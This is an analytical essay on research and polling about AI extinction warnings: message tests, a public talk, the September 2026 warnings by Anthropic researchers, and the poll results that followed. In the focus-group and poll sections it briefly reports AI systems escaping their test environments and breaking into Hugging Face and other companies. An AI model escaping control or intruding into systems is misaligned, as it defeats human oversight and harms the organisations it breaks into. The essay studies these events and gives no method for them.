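Governments and companies did most about asteroids and the year 2000 fault, where measurement could settle the question and someone knew what to do. The table's six rows are too few to prove that these features caused the response, especially as they tend to occur together. Companies also had a financial reason to fix the year 2000 fault, because ignoring it put their own payrolls at risk, whereas the benefits of preventing a nuclear war or an extinction go mostly to people other than those who pay for it.

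Who gives a warning seems to matter less when listeners can check it. Many of the consultants who warned about the year 2000 fault stood to profit from repairs, but a bank could set a computer's clock forward and see whether it failed. Viewers of *The Day After* could not test its depiction of nuclear war in this way. One man who favoured deterrence told a news programme that the film was propaganda and had not changed his mind, while a couple who supported a nuclear freeze thought it would rouse complacent people. AI companies that warn about their own products will meet the same suspicion until outsiders can test their claims.

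### Whether living memory is necessary

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), a Seismic Foundation paper on how to mobilise the public about AI, argues that warnings of extinction fail partly because nobody has experienced anything similar. According to the paper, the 1983 film *The Day After* only appears to be an exception, because many people then still remembered the burning cities of the Second World War and everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima. An AI takeover has no such precedent, so people find it hard to relate to their own lives.

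The film may not be an exception. The surveys found that it hardly changed people's views of policy, and its effect on Reagan is uncertain, although Trippenbach and colleagues say it affected both public opinion and policy. If a film about a danger within living memory could not move average opinion, then living memory of a danger is not enough to do so. Living memory may still have helped the film attract an audience and make the issue more salient.

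Nobody has lived through an asteroid impact with global effects, yet Congress ordered a search for asteroids, and in 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into a small one and changed its orbit. In a 2023 Pew Research Center poll, 60% of Americans said monitoring asteroids should be a top priority for NASA, compared with 12% for sending astronauts back to the Moon.

Living memory is therefore not necessary for a government to act or for voters to approve. But Trippenbach and colleagues are writing about mass mobilisation, and there was no mass movement for asteroid telescopes. Pew asked people to rank asteroids only against NASA's other tasks, not against jobs or hospitals. People had also seen smaller versions of the danger, such as the comet fragments that struck Jupiter in 1994 and the meteor that injured about 1,500 people around Chelyabinsk, Russia, in 2013.

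Asteroid defence was also easy to ask for. It costs the United States at most a few hundred million dollars a year, and no industry would lose money if an asteroid were deflected. A request to fund a few analysts of AI risk would be similar. A request to halt AI development would be much closer to the nuclear freeze, in that companies would have a great deal to lose and rival countries might not stop.

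## What experiments on AI extinction messages have found

Researchers can isolate the effect of a warning by giving it to some people and not to others, which they can't do with a film that half the country watches. Several research teams have tested messages about AI extinction, though not all of them used a comparison group. Their results look contradictory. In one test, extinction was the least persuasive of six themes, but in others, reading or hearing about it clearly changed people's views.

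Part of the explanation is that the researchers measured different things, each of which can change without the others. Suppose a teacher reads an article about AI extinction. Her belief changes if she raises her estimate of the chance from 2% to 10%, and her concern changes if she lies awake over it. Her priorities change if she decides that reducing the risk deserves public money more than hospitals do. She takes action if she writes to her legislator.

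### Messages ranked against one another

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Participants chose the messages most likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Messages about jobs did best on average, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk came last.

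The test used a forced-choice method called maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. In each of 15 questions, a person saw four of the messages, chosen at random, and picked the most and least compelling. On average, a person saw each message three or four times, alongside different messages. A simple way to score a message is to subtract its "least compelling" picks from its "most compelling" picks, then divide by the number of times people saw it. For example, a message that people saw 1,000 times, and picked as most compelling 350 times and least compelling 150 times, would score +0.2.

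Forced choice separates messages better than ratings do, because many people will give every message four out of five. But each question produces one winner and one loser, so the scores always average zero. If 200 of 1,000 people signed a petition after reading the jobs message, and 150 of another 1,000 signed after reading the extinction message, jobs would rank above extinction. The ranking would be the same if only two people signed after the first and one after the second. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that existential risk "is not an effective theme for engaging the public", but a ranking can show only that people found it less compelling than the alternatives.

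Participants were also predicting their own behaviour, and they may have been wrong. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to their own job with political action. They often thought it was up to them to retrain. The winning theme might therefore worry people a lot without leading many of them to write letters.

Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, although the paper's abstract says it ranked last "across all demographics". Messages about weapons of mass destruction did somewhat better, especially among Trump voters and the oldest participants. Those messages also describe catastrophe, so existential risk messages may do poorly less because of the size of the danger than because they don't show how it would happen. Each theme had only three messages, so one bad sentence can greatly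 lower a theme's average. A line about an AI therapist who made the speaker doubt reality lowered the score for mental health, which would otherwise have been about zero.

Trippenbach and colleagues are campaigners who want to mobilise the public, so they have a strategy to defend. They are not obviously biased against extinction messages, since they take the risk seriously and say that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act. They argue that anger over jobs and children could lead to safety testing, independent audits and liability rules, which would also reduce catastrophic risks, but they accept that it might lead only to parental controls on chatbots. They explain the low score partly by terror management theory, which they did not test and whose central experiment has failed to replicate.

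A British trial came closer to measuring action. The research group Social Change Lab proposed it in a funding request, Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*. The group planned to test messages about different AI harms and record real steps such as signing a petition, and it too wanted to produce evidence that campaigners could use. The results, reported in March 2026, covered 3,467 British adults. On the trial's index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58 and extinction 14. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, but that total does not show which harm persuaded them.

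Extinction messages have ranked last in both the United States and Britain, which makes it less likely that the American result was an accident of wording. The results differ more on which messages work best. Messages about jobs ranked first in the American test, which included no environmental messages, but did only moderately well in Britain.

### Warnings read on their own

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly studied whether human-like wording, such as saying that AI systems "think", changes how people see AI. Of the 815 Americans they recruited, 718 read articles explaining language models or recommendation systems, in either human-like or plain wording. The wording made little or no difference to almost every outcome.

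The other 97 people read excerpts from three published articles about the severe dangers of AI. Hou and colleagues added this packet to check that a single session of reading could change people's views. Readers came to see AI's effect on society less favourably and lost some of their confidence in safety testing. The results were about 147,000 times as likely if views on AI's effect on society had shifted as if they had not. This ratio, called a Bayes factor, was 37 for confidence in safety testing. For views on who is responsible for harm from AI and on whether AI would replace workers, the results mostly showed no change or were inconclusive. The evidence was also inconclusive for views on loss of human control, the measured outcome closest to extinction.

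This part of the study compared people's later answers only with their own earlier ones. The question about society was the same both times, but the questions about safety testing and loss of control changed, and everyone answered them in the same order. The change in questions may explain some of the lost confidence in testing. If the loss is real, it is awkward for the many campaigners who want governments to require tests. A reader who comes to believe that AI is dangerous and that tests can't make it safe might support a ban or decide that nothing will help.

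A master's student at Oxford randomly divided 1,200 Americans into four groups. One read a frightening article about catastrophic AI risks, one read a version that stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and one read a version that moved from fear to hope. The fourth was a control group.

| Outcome | What the articles did |
|---|---|
| Rating of extinction risk, from 1 to 7 | The frightening article raised it most, then the mixed one, then the hopeful one |
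| Support for a federal agency to regulate AI | All three raised it by similar amounts |
| Support for a six-month pause in some AI development | The frightening article had the strongest effect |
| Intention to read or talk more about the risks | The frightening and hopeful articles both raised it slightly |

In the control group, 2% of people gave extinction risk the highest rating, compared with 9% of those who read the frightening article. Yet readers of the frightening article were no more supportive of regulation than readers of the hopeful one. Readers of the hopeful article were more confident that regulation would work, which fits Witte's emphasis on efficacy. The student wrote only one article for each tone, so the articles may have differed in more than tone. The student also tested many outcomes without firm predictions, which makes chance findings more likely.

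Single arguments have shifted opinion less. The research group AI Impacts polled about 570 Americans over four rounds. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would lead to humanity's extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one of eleven short arguments, and then estimated it again. In the main round of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it. Estimates rose by about 1.3 percentage points on average, a small change relative to the average estimate of 24%.

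In an earlier round, each argument came with counterarguments printed below it. Of the 40 people in that round, 21 lowered their estimates and seven raised them. The sample is small, but this version may be more realistic, because people who hear a warning about AI outside an experiment often hear from a critic as well.

AI Impacts also included a dummy argument, which mentioned only that AI might contribute a great deal to music. Participants rated it the third most compelling of the eleven, although it was among the worst at raising their estimates. People can evidently find an argument compelling without taking it as a reason to expect extinction, which is another reason for caution about tests that ask which message is most compelling. The argument from expert opinion did worst at raising estimates, possibly because the figure it gave for experts' estimates, about 5%, was lower than many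 participants' own answers. With around 45 readers for each argument, though, the order of the eleven is not reliable.

A pilot by Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, found much larger self-reported shifts. After spending an average of three minutes with material on catastrophic risks, 79% of participants said they were more concerned and 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation. But asking people whether a text has changed their minds encourages them to say yes. AI Impacts asked people for an estimate before and after, and found that most did not change their answer.

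### An hour with a persuasive speaker

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes a much longer exposure. In March 2026 Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, spoke at Harvard for 13 minutes. He then spent about 35 minutes in conversation with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher who raised counterarguments, and took questions from the audience. About 180 people came, and 89 completed the same survey before and after.

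The median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%, but the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Participants chose from seven bands, such as 40–60%, and the researchers used the middle of each band. The median rose by a whole band even though 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times. Another 29 gave a higher answer the second time, and six gave a lower one.

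People who knew least about the subject changed their estimates the most. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimates, nobody lowered theirs, and the mean rose by 12 points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to appreciate the counterarguments, but two people are too few to support any explanation.

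Unlike typical voters, the attendees had chosen to spend an evening hearing about a book with that title, and their average estimate beforehand was about twice the one that AI Impacts recorded. Agreement that reducing extinction risk should be a global priority rose only from 93% to 96%, but it had little room to grow. The survey's instruction to assume that companies would proceed "largely unimpeded" probably raised people's estimates. The study had no comparison group of people who skipped the event, and Soares both gave the talk and co-wrote the paper. The results are fair evidence that an hour of argument can change the views of interested newcomers, but they can't show whether the change lasted a week or would occur among people who would never have come.

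### Real incidents and invented victims

The research firm Engagious ran focus groups in July and August 2026 with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Participants turned a dial as they listened to scripts to show how they were responding from moment to moment. The first script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as reasons to worry about catastrophe. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not.

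For the second round, Engagious replaced the three executives with the story of the OpenAI system that had escaped its test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Catastrophic risks that had seemed like scaremongering in July now seemed plausible.

The story probably helped, but its effect is hard to isolate because Engagious also changed other parts of the script between rounds. It replaced the claim that AI makes people "dumber" with the claim that AI is dehumanising, and added an admission that the dangers sounded like science fiction. The summary gives no scores or participant numbers. Focus groups are good at showing why a message fails, such as conservatives' distrust of the executives, but poor at measuring how much better another message does.

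In the first round, participants supported all six policies that Engagious described, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The policies discussed in the research included testing by the Department of Energy, mandatory incident reports and a "kill switch" for emergencies. Conservatives preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general. A government that wants support for safety rules may therefore not need to persuade anyone that AI could cause extinction.

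*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment in which the most compelling story was about an identifiable victim of a nerve agent designed by AI. That story was invented, while the others came from news reports, so a danger does not always have to be real to be persuasive. An identifiable victim may persuade people partly as a real incident does, by giving them something to picture. But communicators who invent a victim have to disclose that the victim is not real.

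### Why the results seem to conflict

Most of these findings are compatible, given what each message was compared with and what the researchers measured. The table labels support for a policy separately from priority because support is a weaker measure, since a person can support any number of policies but rank only one problem first.

| Study | What researchers compared | What they measured | Result for warnings of catastrophe |
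|---|---|---|---|
| Trippenbach and colleagues | Six themes | People's predictions of what would make them act | Extinction ranked last |
| Social Change Lab | Several AI harms | Willingness to act, and a petition | Extinction ranked last |
| Hou and colleagues | The same 97 people before and after | Belief | Darker views of AI's effect on society and of safety testing |
| Oxford experiment | Three articles and a control group | Belief, policy support and intended action | Higher on each, by amounts that depended on tone |
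| AI Impacts | The same people before and after | Belief | Up 1.3 points without counterarguments |
| Harvard event | The same 89 people before and after | Belief and agreement that the risk is a priority | Mean estimate up about 6 points |
| Engagious | Two scripts in successive rounds | Belief and policy support | More plausible with a real incident |

A warning can raise someone's estimate of the chance of extinction from 5% to 10%, even if she thinks a message about her son's job would be more likely to make her act. Length also matters. A single sentence about extinction has to overcome disbelief first, whereas people already accept the idea of job losses. Hou and colleagues' readers had several pages in which to be persuaded, and the Harvard audience had an hour.

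The Harvard survey also let people agree that extinction risk is a priority without asking whether AI should come before healthcare or poverty. When Coleman and colleagues asked Americans to rank extinction against such problems, it came sixth of eight. None of the studies in the table tracked what people did over the following months. There is therefore fairly good evidence that warnings change beliefs, at least in the short run, but very little that they change behaviour. The low rankings are a reason for campaigners to try other messages first, but they do not show that warnings of extinction discourage people from acting.

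### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Critics worry instead that warnings of extinction work too well and draw attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions, invasions of privacy and misinformation. The editors of *Nature* made this case in 2023, and *Big bang, low bar* quotes their view that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". Some critics add that the distraction benefits the industry. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender complained in *Scientific American* that too much AI research comes from corporate laboratories or from academics with industry funding.

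*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the argument that talk of extinction takes attention from present harms. According to this argument, it does so by feeding hype and investment, letting executives dominate policy debates while they ask to regulate themselves, helping companies steer discussion towards the future, and leading politicians to legislate about future systems.

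They find little support for the first step. Funding for generative AI rose to $25.2 billion, almost eight times its 2022 level, but the success of ChatGPT explains that more simply than fear of extinction does. Executives also dominated debates about tobacco and energy, where they played down the dangers. Politicians have not ignored present harms. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks. As for the second step, attention to one danger can increase attention to others, and a rule written for present harms may also reduce future ones.

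Much of this is persuasive, but it mostly shows that present harms still receive attention. The critics claim that these harms would receive more if people talked less about extinction, which could still be true even though politicians have passed some laws. Swoboda and colleagues concede that some trade-offs are real. For example, cleaning biased material out of training data may do nothing to prevent an AI takeover, so a company that worries about one danger may spend less on the other. One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in AI development in 2023, so they are not neutral in this dispute.

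In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether such narratives distract the public from those harms. They ran three experiments in 2024, the first with 3,000 Americans, the second with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third with 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five news headlines and opening paragraphs about AI as an existential threat. Others read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read none. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how serious they would be.

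As expected, the existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce worry about the present. Ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harm rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the second rise could be due to chance after accounting for the number of tests. People thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they read.

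One result suggested that existential headlines distract people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who saw these headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, just short of significance after the same allowance. In the third and largest experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A real effect of 0.42 points would have had a good chance of appearing again in the larger sample, so the earlier result was probably due to chance too.

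*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* treats this study as conclusive and says of the distraction claim that it "simply is not true". Hoes herself was more careful, saying in a University of Zurich press release only that talking about distant dangers does not automatically make people less alert to current ones.

Her version is right, because the experiments measured beliefs after a few minutes' reading. People can also rate themselves as worried about every risk at once, but budgets are limited. Suppose a regulator has 20 investigators working on discrimination by AI systems, and after a year of alarming headlines, ministers tell it to move five of them to loss of control. A quarter fewer people would then be investigating discrimination, even if the public were as worried about it as before. Time for legislative hearings and space on newspaper front pages are limited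 too. An opinion experiment can't detect these shifts in staff, hearing time or coverage, and the people who allocate staff and money were not the participants who read the headlines.

To test the claim properly, researchers would have to track budgets, staff and legislation over several years and compare places where extinction became a political issue with similar places where it did not. In the single case of California, the legislature's 2025 session passed both SB 53, a law on catastrophic risks, and a law on companion chatbots, which addresses a present harm. Lawmakers could evidently attend to both, but nobody knows what else they would have passed if extinction had never come up.

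## The warnings of September 2026 and the polls that followed

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published the one-sentence statement that ranked AI extinction with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose work on neural networks helped make modern AI possible. The statement gave no probability, date or remedy, so people who disagreed about all three could sign it. The warnings of September 2026 were more specific, with a percentage, a time limit and an accusation against a particular company.

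### From a resignation to the White House

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, quit in the second week of September. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Coxon accused the company of "gambling with our lives" and said that people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all". In a post on 8 September, Coxon wrote that no other human activity was as dangerous.

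Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, backed Coxon up the same day. He still worked at the company, which made him harder to dismiss as disgruntled than a former employee. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he wrote, and he put the chance of that happening within a decade above 10%. *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (Scribner, 2026) reports that by the next day Senator Bernie Sanders was calling on his colleagues to meet about the danger.

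By 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published a long essay urging the leading American AI companies to cooperate on slowing down. Elon Musk and Sam Altman endorsed it. Two days later President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press.

Trump's tone then softened, though his willingness to act on the danger changed less. In early November, after the voluntary accord with AI companies and the creation of a task force, he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided that they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. On 19 November, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

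Public opinion may have contributed to this. In late September, with congressional elections due on 3 November, 67% of American adults disapproved of the president's handling of AI (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). But security officials and company executives were also pressing him, and nobody outside the White House can tell which of these pressures mattered most.

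### What the polls asked

In the first large poll after the warnings, the firm Public First questioned 2,064 American adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September. According to Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. These add up to 63%, which news reports rounded to "about two-thirds". Another 22% saw a very small risk or none.

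In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll published on 18 September, most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. On 30 September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival". A Reuters/Ipsos poll of registered voters, which ended on 5 October, found that 62% worried that AI could get out of control and endanger humanity's future, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (商傳媒, 2026).

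Two polls taken before the warnings produced much lower figures. In March, YouGov found that 41% of Americans were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, though the question did not specify AI. In a poll by the magazine *The Argument* in late May and early June, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

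| Poll | When in 2026 | Who answered | Question, in short | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | March | Adults | Are you concerned that a technology will end the human race? | 41% concerned |
| The Argument | 29 May to 3 June | 3,008 registered voters | Is AI likely to make humanity extinct? | 27% likely |
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September | 2,064 adults | How big is the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity? | 63% at least moderate |
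| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September | Adults | Are you concerned that future AI could threaten human survival? | 73% concerned |
| Reuters/Ipsos | 30 September to 5 October | Registered voters | Are you worried that AI could escape control and endanger humanity's future? | 62% worried |

The figures in the last column more than double over the summer, but much of that increase could have come from differences between the polls' questions rather than from a change in opinion. For example, a bus driver who put the chance of AI causing human extinction at 5% throughout the summer would tell *The Argument* that extinction was unlikely. He might well tell Public First that the risk was moderate, because 5% is a lot when everyone's life is at stake, and he would tell Quinnipiac that he was concerned.

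"Concerned" is especially ambiguous. Some people answer based on how likely they think the event is, and others based on how bad it would be. Someone who thinks AI extinction is almost impossible can still say it concerns them because they would hate it to happen. So the 73% doesn't measure how many Americans expect a catastrophe, or even how many think one is reasonably likely.

Answers about what to do depend just as much on the choices a pollster offers. Public First asked people whether AI was already "good enough" and companies should pause development to reduce the risks, or whether companies should carry on because of the benefits. People chose the pause by 48% to 31%. Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. Many people who choose a pause over carrying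 on apparently prefer something in between. Quoting only the 48% would overstate support for a halt, while quoting only the 30% would hide how few people want to continue at the present pace.

Quinnipiac also asked whether people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing so. Even after a summer of news about agents that had escaped their test environments, 52% chose humans and 33% chose agents. This suggests that officials could win public support for safety rules more easily by talking about misuse. It does not show that misuse is the more likely route to extinction, since most people have seen other people do terrible things with technology but have never seen a machine do so for its own ends.

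### Whether the warnings changed opinion

To show that the warnings changed public opinion, a pollster would at least need to have asked the same question shortly before and shortly after 8 September. Quinnipiac has something close to this, though not about extinction. It has asked three times whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives.

| Date | More harm than good | More good than harm | No opinion |
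|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 44% | 38% | 18% |
| March 2026 | 55% | 34% | 11% |
| September 2026 | 53% | 34% | 13% |

The increase came before the warnings. According to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the March survey covered 1,397 adults and had a margin of error of 3.3 points. If the September survey was about as precise, the two-point fall between the surveys has a margin of error of nearly five points. A rise of more than about three points is therefore unlikely.

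The item shows that the warnings did not make people more negative about AI in general, at least by the end of the month. It doesn't measure whether the warnings made people more afraid for humanity's survival, because someone can become much more afraid of extinction while still expecting AI to help with everyday tasks.

YouGov has repeated a more relevant question. According to its *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives said in 2023 that they worried AI would wipe out the human race. By September 2026 the figures were 61% and 44%. Because the question stayed the same, this is good evidence that liberals have become more worried. But the two polls were three years apart. ChatGPT was a few months old at the time of the first, and by the second AI agents were breaking into companies. One week of posts can therefore explain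 only part of the change, and perhaps none of it.

Other surveys found that worry was growing well before Coxon resigned. In *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, McClain and Park (2026) reported in August that Americans had grown more worried over the years and that young adults' concern was still rising, with jobs a large part of it. YouGov reported growing worry in Britain too, in *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, published in the week of the warnings.

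Even a sudden jump in September would have had several possible causes. In June the US Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to take two of its models offline. Details of the July Hugging Face break-in were still coming out in mid-September. Quinnipiac introduced its results by referring to "recent warnings about rogue AI agents", which covers both the incidents and the researchers' posts. Respondents probably did not separate them either.

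Trump made his "hoax" remark on the second of Politico's three polling days, so Public First could look for an effect by comparing the Trump voters who answered on the first day with those who answered on the last. The comparison would be weak because the groups are small. If about 600 of the 2,064 respondents had voted for Trump, about 200 of them would have answered each day, and only a shift of nine or ten points would be distinguishable from chance. People who answer a survey immediately may also differ from those who take two days. A larger poll with daily results could show whether a president's dismissal of a risk changes his supporters' minds, which the published totals cannot.

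Those totals show that Trump's supporters were not unanimous. According to Anadolu Agency, 60% of people who had voted for him in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, compared with 70% of those who had voted for Kamala Harris. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported a wider gap in a poll of 18 to 21 September, with 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans calling the risks of AI "very serious". The parties seem to disagree less about whether a danger exists than about how serious it is. If liberals' concern keeps rising and conservatives' stays the same, AI risk could become a partisan issue, as climate change did, and warnings would then persuade fewer of the people who do not already accept them.

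### Worry and votes

Before September, AI had very low salience, meaning that few people considered it one of the most important problems. In *The Argument*'s poll of 3,008 voters, 6% put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct but did not rank it in their top two. They made up more than nine in ten of those who expected extinction.

This looks absurd, but there are kinder explanations than the indifference suggested by Jain's headline. Someone may say "likely" in a survey after only a few seconds' thought, or may believe it but see nothing that a vote could do. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota who spoke to Ortutay and Sanders, brought up the *Terminator* films and then said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." In Witte's terms, he sees a threat but lacks efficacy. His main worry, though, was that self-driving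 trucks would take his job.

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September, in which 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. About eight in ten thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. Voters who share that view but trust neither party have no obvious way to express it at an election, so politicians may see little to gain from the issue even if many people worry about it.

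In the campaign, AI came up mostly as a local and economic issue. Data centres, which use a lot of electricity, were a prominent issue in several major races. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 56% of voters wanted limits on building them, and 84% saw AI as a threat to American workers, compared with 74% for foreign competition, 73% for big companies and 60% for illegal immigration. International Business Times' *Most U.S. Voters Want Stricter AI Rules* (2026) also led with the threat to workers. Later in October, ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reported that most people still held both views.

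Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who has warned of catastrophe, said that AI was not the issue most Americans cared about most and should not be. That is a sensible position for someone who wants the risk taken seriously. A government can employ a few analysts even if voters care more about their wages than about extinction. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans already wanted stricter rules. It would be easy to find out whether the September warnings raised the 6% by asking *The Argument*'s question again, and the answer would be more useful to a politician than another poll on how many people are concerned.

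### How a warning grows as it spreads

In 1988 the geographer Roger Kasperson and colleagues proposed a theory, the social amplification of risk, to explain why some minor hazards cause an uproar and some serious ones do not. They compared news of a danger to a radio signal. Scientists, journalists, officials and campaigners receive the signal and pass it on, and each can strengthen, weaken or change it. People then act on the version that reaches them, and the effects of their actions spread outwards.

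A 1987 accident in Goiânia, Brazil, shows how the effects of a hazard can spread beyond the people it physically harms. Scavengers broke open an abandoned radiotherapy machine and spread radioactive caesium around the city. Four people died within weeks and about 250 were contaminated. More than 100,000 people queued to be checked for contamination, and buyers elsewhere in Brazil refused goods from the region, even those that had been nowhere near the caesium.

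The September warnings fit the pattern quite well. Hubinger gave a personal estimate in a post. The next day, *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) reported that "Anthropic researchers" had warned that rogue superintelligent AI could destroy humanity and had put the odds "in the double-digits". Hubinger's two sentences had given only his own view and had not mentioned that mechanism. The article also said that researchers "shook the world" by acknowledging a non-zero chance of extinction, yet it lists earlier estimates from Musk (about 20%), Amodei (10–25% for a catastrophic outcome) and Hinton (10–20%), who called such figures wild guesses. Hubinger added hardly any new evidence about AI, but a colleague had just resigned and millions of people were listening.

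Trump's remark, by contrast, attenuated the signal, in Kasperson's terms. The theory gives attenuation as much weight as amplification. For years before 2026, editors and officials had attenuated warnings of AI extinction by treating them as science fiction and seldom passing them on.

The theory has two weaknesses here. It can explain almost any outcome afterwards, by calling a strong response amplification and a weak one attenuation, but it doesn't predict which will happen. The word "amplification" also implies that there is a correct level of alarm. In Goiânia, doctors could measure the radiation and say that most of the people in the queue were safe. Nobody can measure the risk of AI extinction that way, so a critic who says the press exaggerated Hubinger's warning is assuming an answer to the question in dispute. It is fairer to object to particular changes, such as reporting one person's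 guess as a company's estimate, which are mistakes whatever the true risk is.

### When the messenger builds the product

Unlike people who warn about asteroids, Hubinger and Amodei work for a company that builds the systems they warn about. Some listeners may take their warnings as candour from people who know the technology best, or as marketing, since a product that could end the world must be very powerful. Others may hear a confession and naturally ask why they don't stop.

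In Politico's poll, about half of Americans said that AI leaders who warn of human extinction genuinely believe it, and 26% said the warnings were marketing to make AI products seem more powerful or important. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and only 3% had a lot. The same poll found that 86% wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. These results are compatible, because a person can believe that an executive is sincere about the danger, trust him less for that reason, and be unwilling to let him write the rules.

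Listeners should learn more from a warning when giving it goes against the speaker's interests. In a 1966 experiment by the psychologist Elaine Walster and colleagues, a convicted criminal persuaded people when he argued for giving prosecutors more power, which was against his own interest, but not when he argued for giving them less. Suppose that half of 100 executives believe AI could kill everyone. If a public warning drives customers away, perhaps 30 of the believers and only 3 of the others will give one, so about 91% of the warnings will be sincere. If warnings attract investors, 40 believers and 30 others might give one, and the figure falls to 57%.

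Critics think AI companies are in the second situation, partly because of timing. Companies that need enormous sums from private investors or a public share sale have a reason to make their technology sound as momentous as possible just before they ask for the money. In the week of Politico's poll, *The Express Tribune* ran a headline about OpenAI considering a "$1.2 trillion funding round". A call for everyone to slow down can also help whichever company is ahead, since its rivals would have to slow down too.

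It is reasonable to suspect that AI executives issue warnings to help sell shares, but the timing is poor evidence of this. AI companies have been raising money almost continuously for years, so nearly any warning would come shortly before a sale of shares. A deal in 2026 also makes it hard to explain why Amodei and Altman signed the extinction statement in 2023. Warnings can put investors off, too, because they invite regulation and lawsuits. American securities law requires a company that sells shares to the public to disclose the serious risks it knows about, and an executive who sold shares while keeping quiet about a danger he believed in would deserve more suspicion than one who spoke about it.

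The marketing theory fits Coxon least well, because he gave up his job and accused his employer of recklessness. He probably meant what he wrote, but he could still be wrong, and someone who leaves a company over a danger may be less inclined afterwards to look for reasons to doubt it. Hubinger's position is harder to interpret because he agreed with the accusation but stayed. He may think he can do more good inside the company, but people who already distrust AI companies will probably take his agreement as a confession.

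Executives can make their warnings more credible by accepting losses that a marketer would avoid. OpenAI and Anthropic said in the summer of 2026 that they had each halted some development over safety concerns and resumed it after adding safeguards. Such halts are better evidence of sincerity than an essay, but the companies themselves decided when to stop, when to resume and what to tell the public. Inspectors with access to their records could confirm how long the halts lasted and what they cost.
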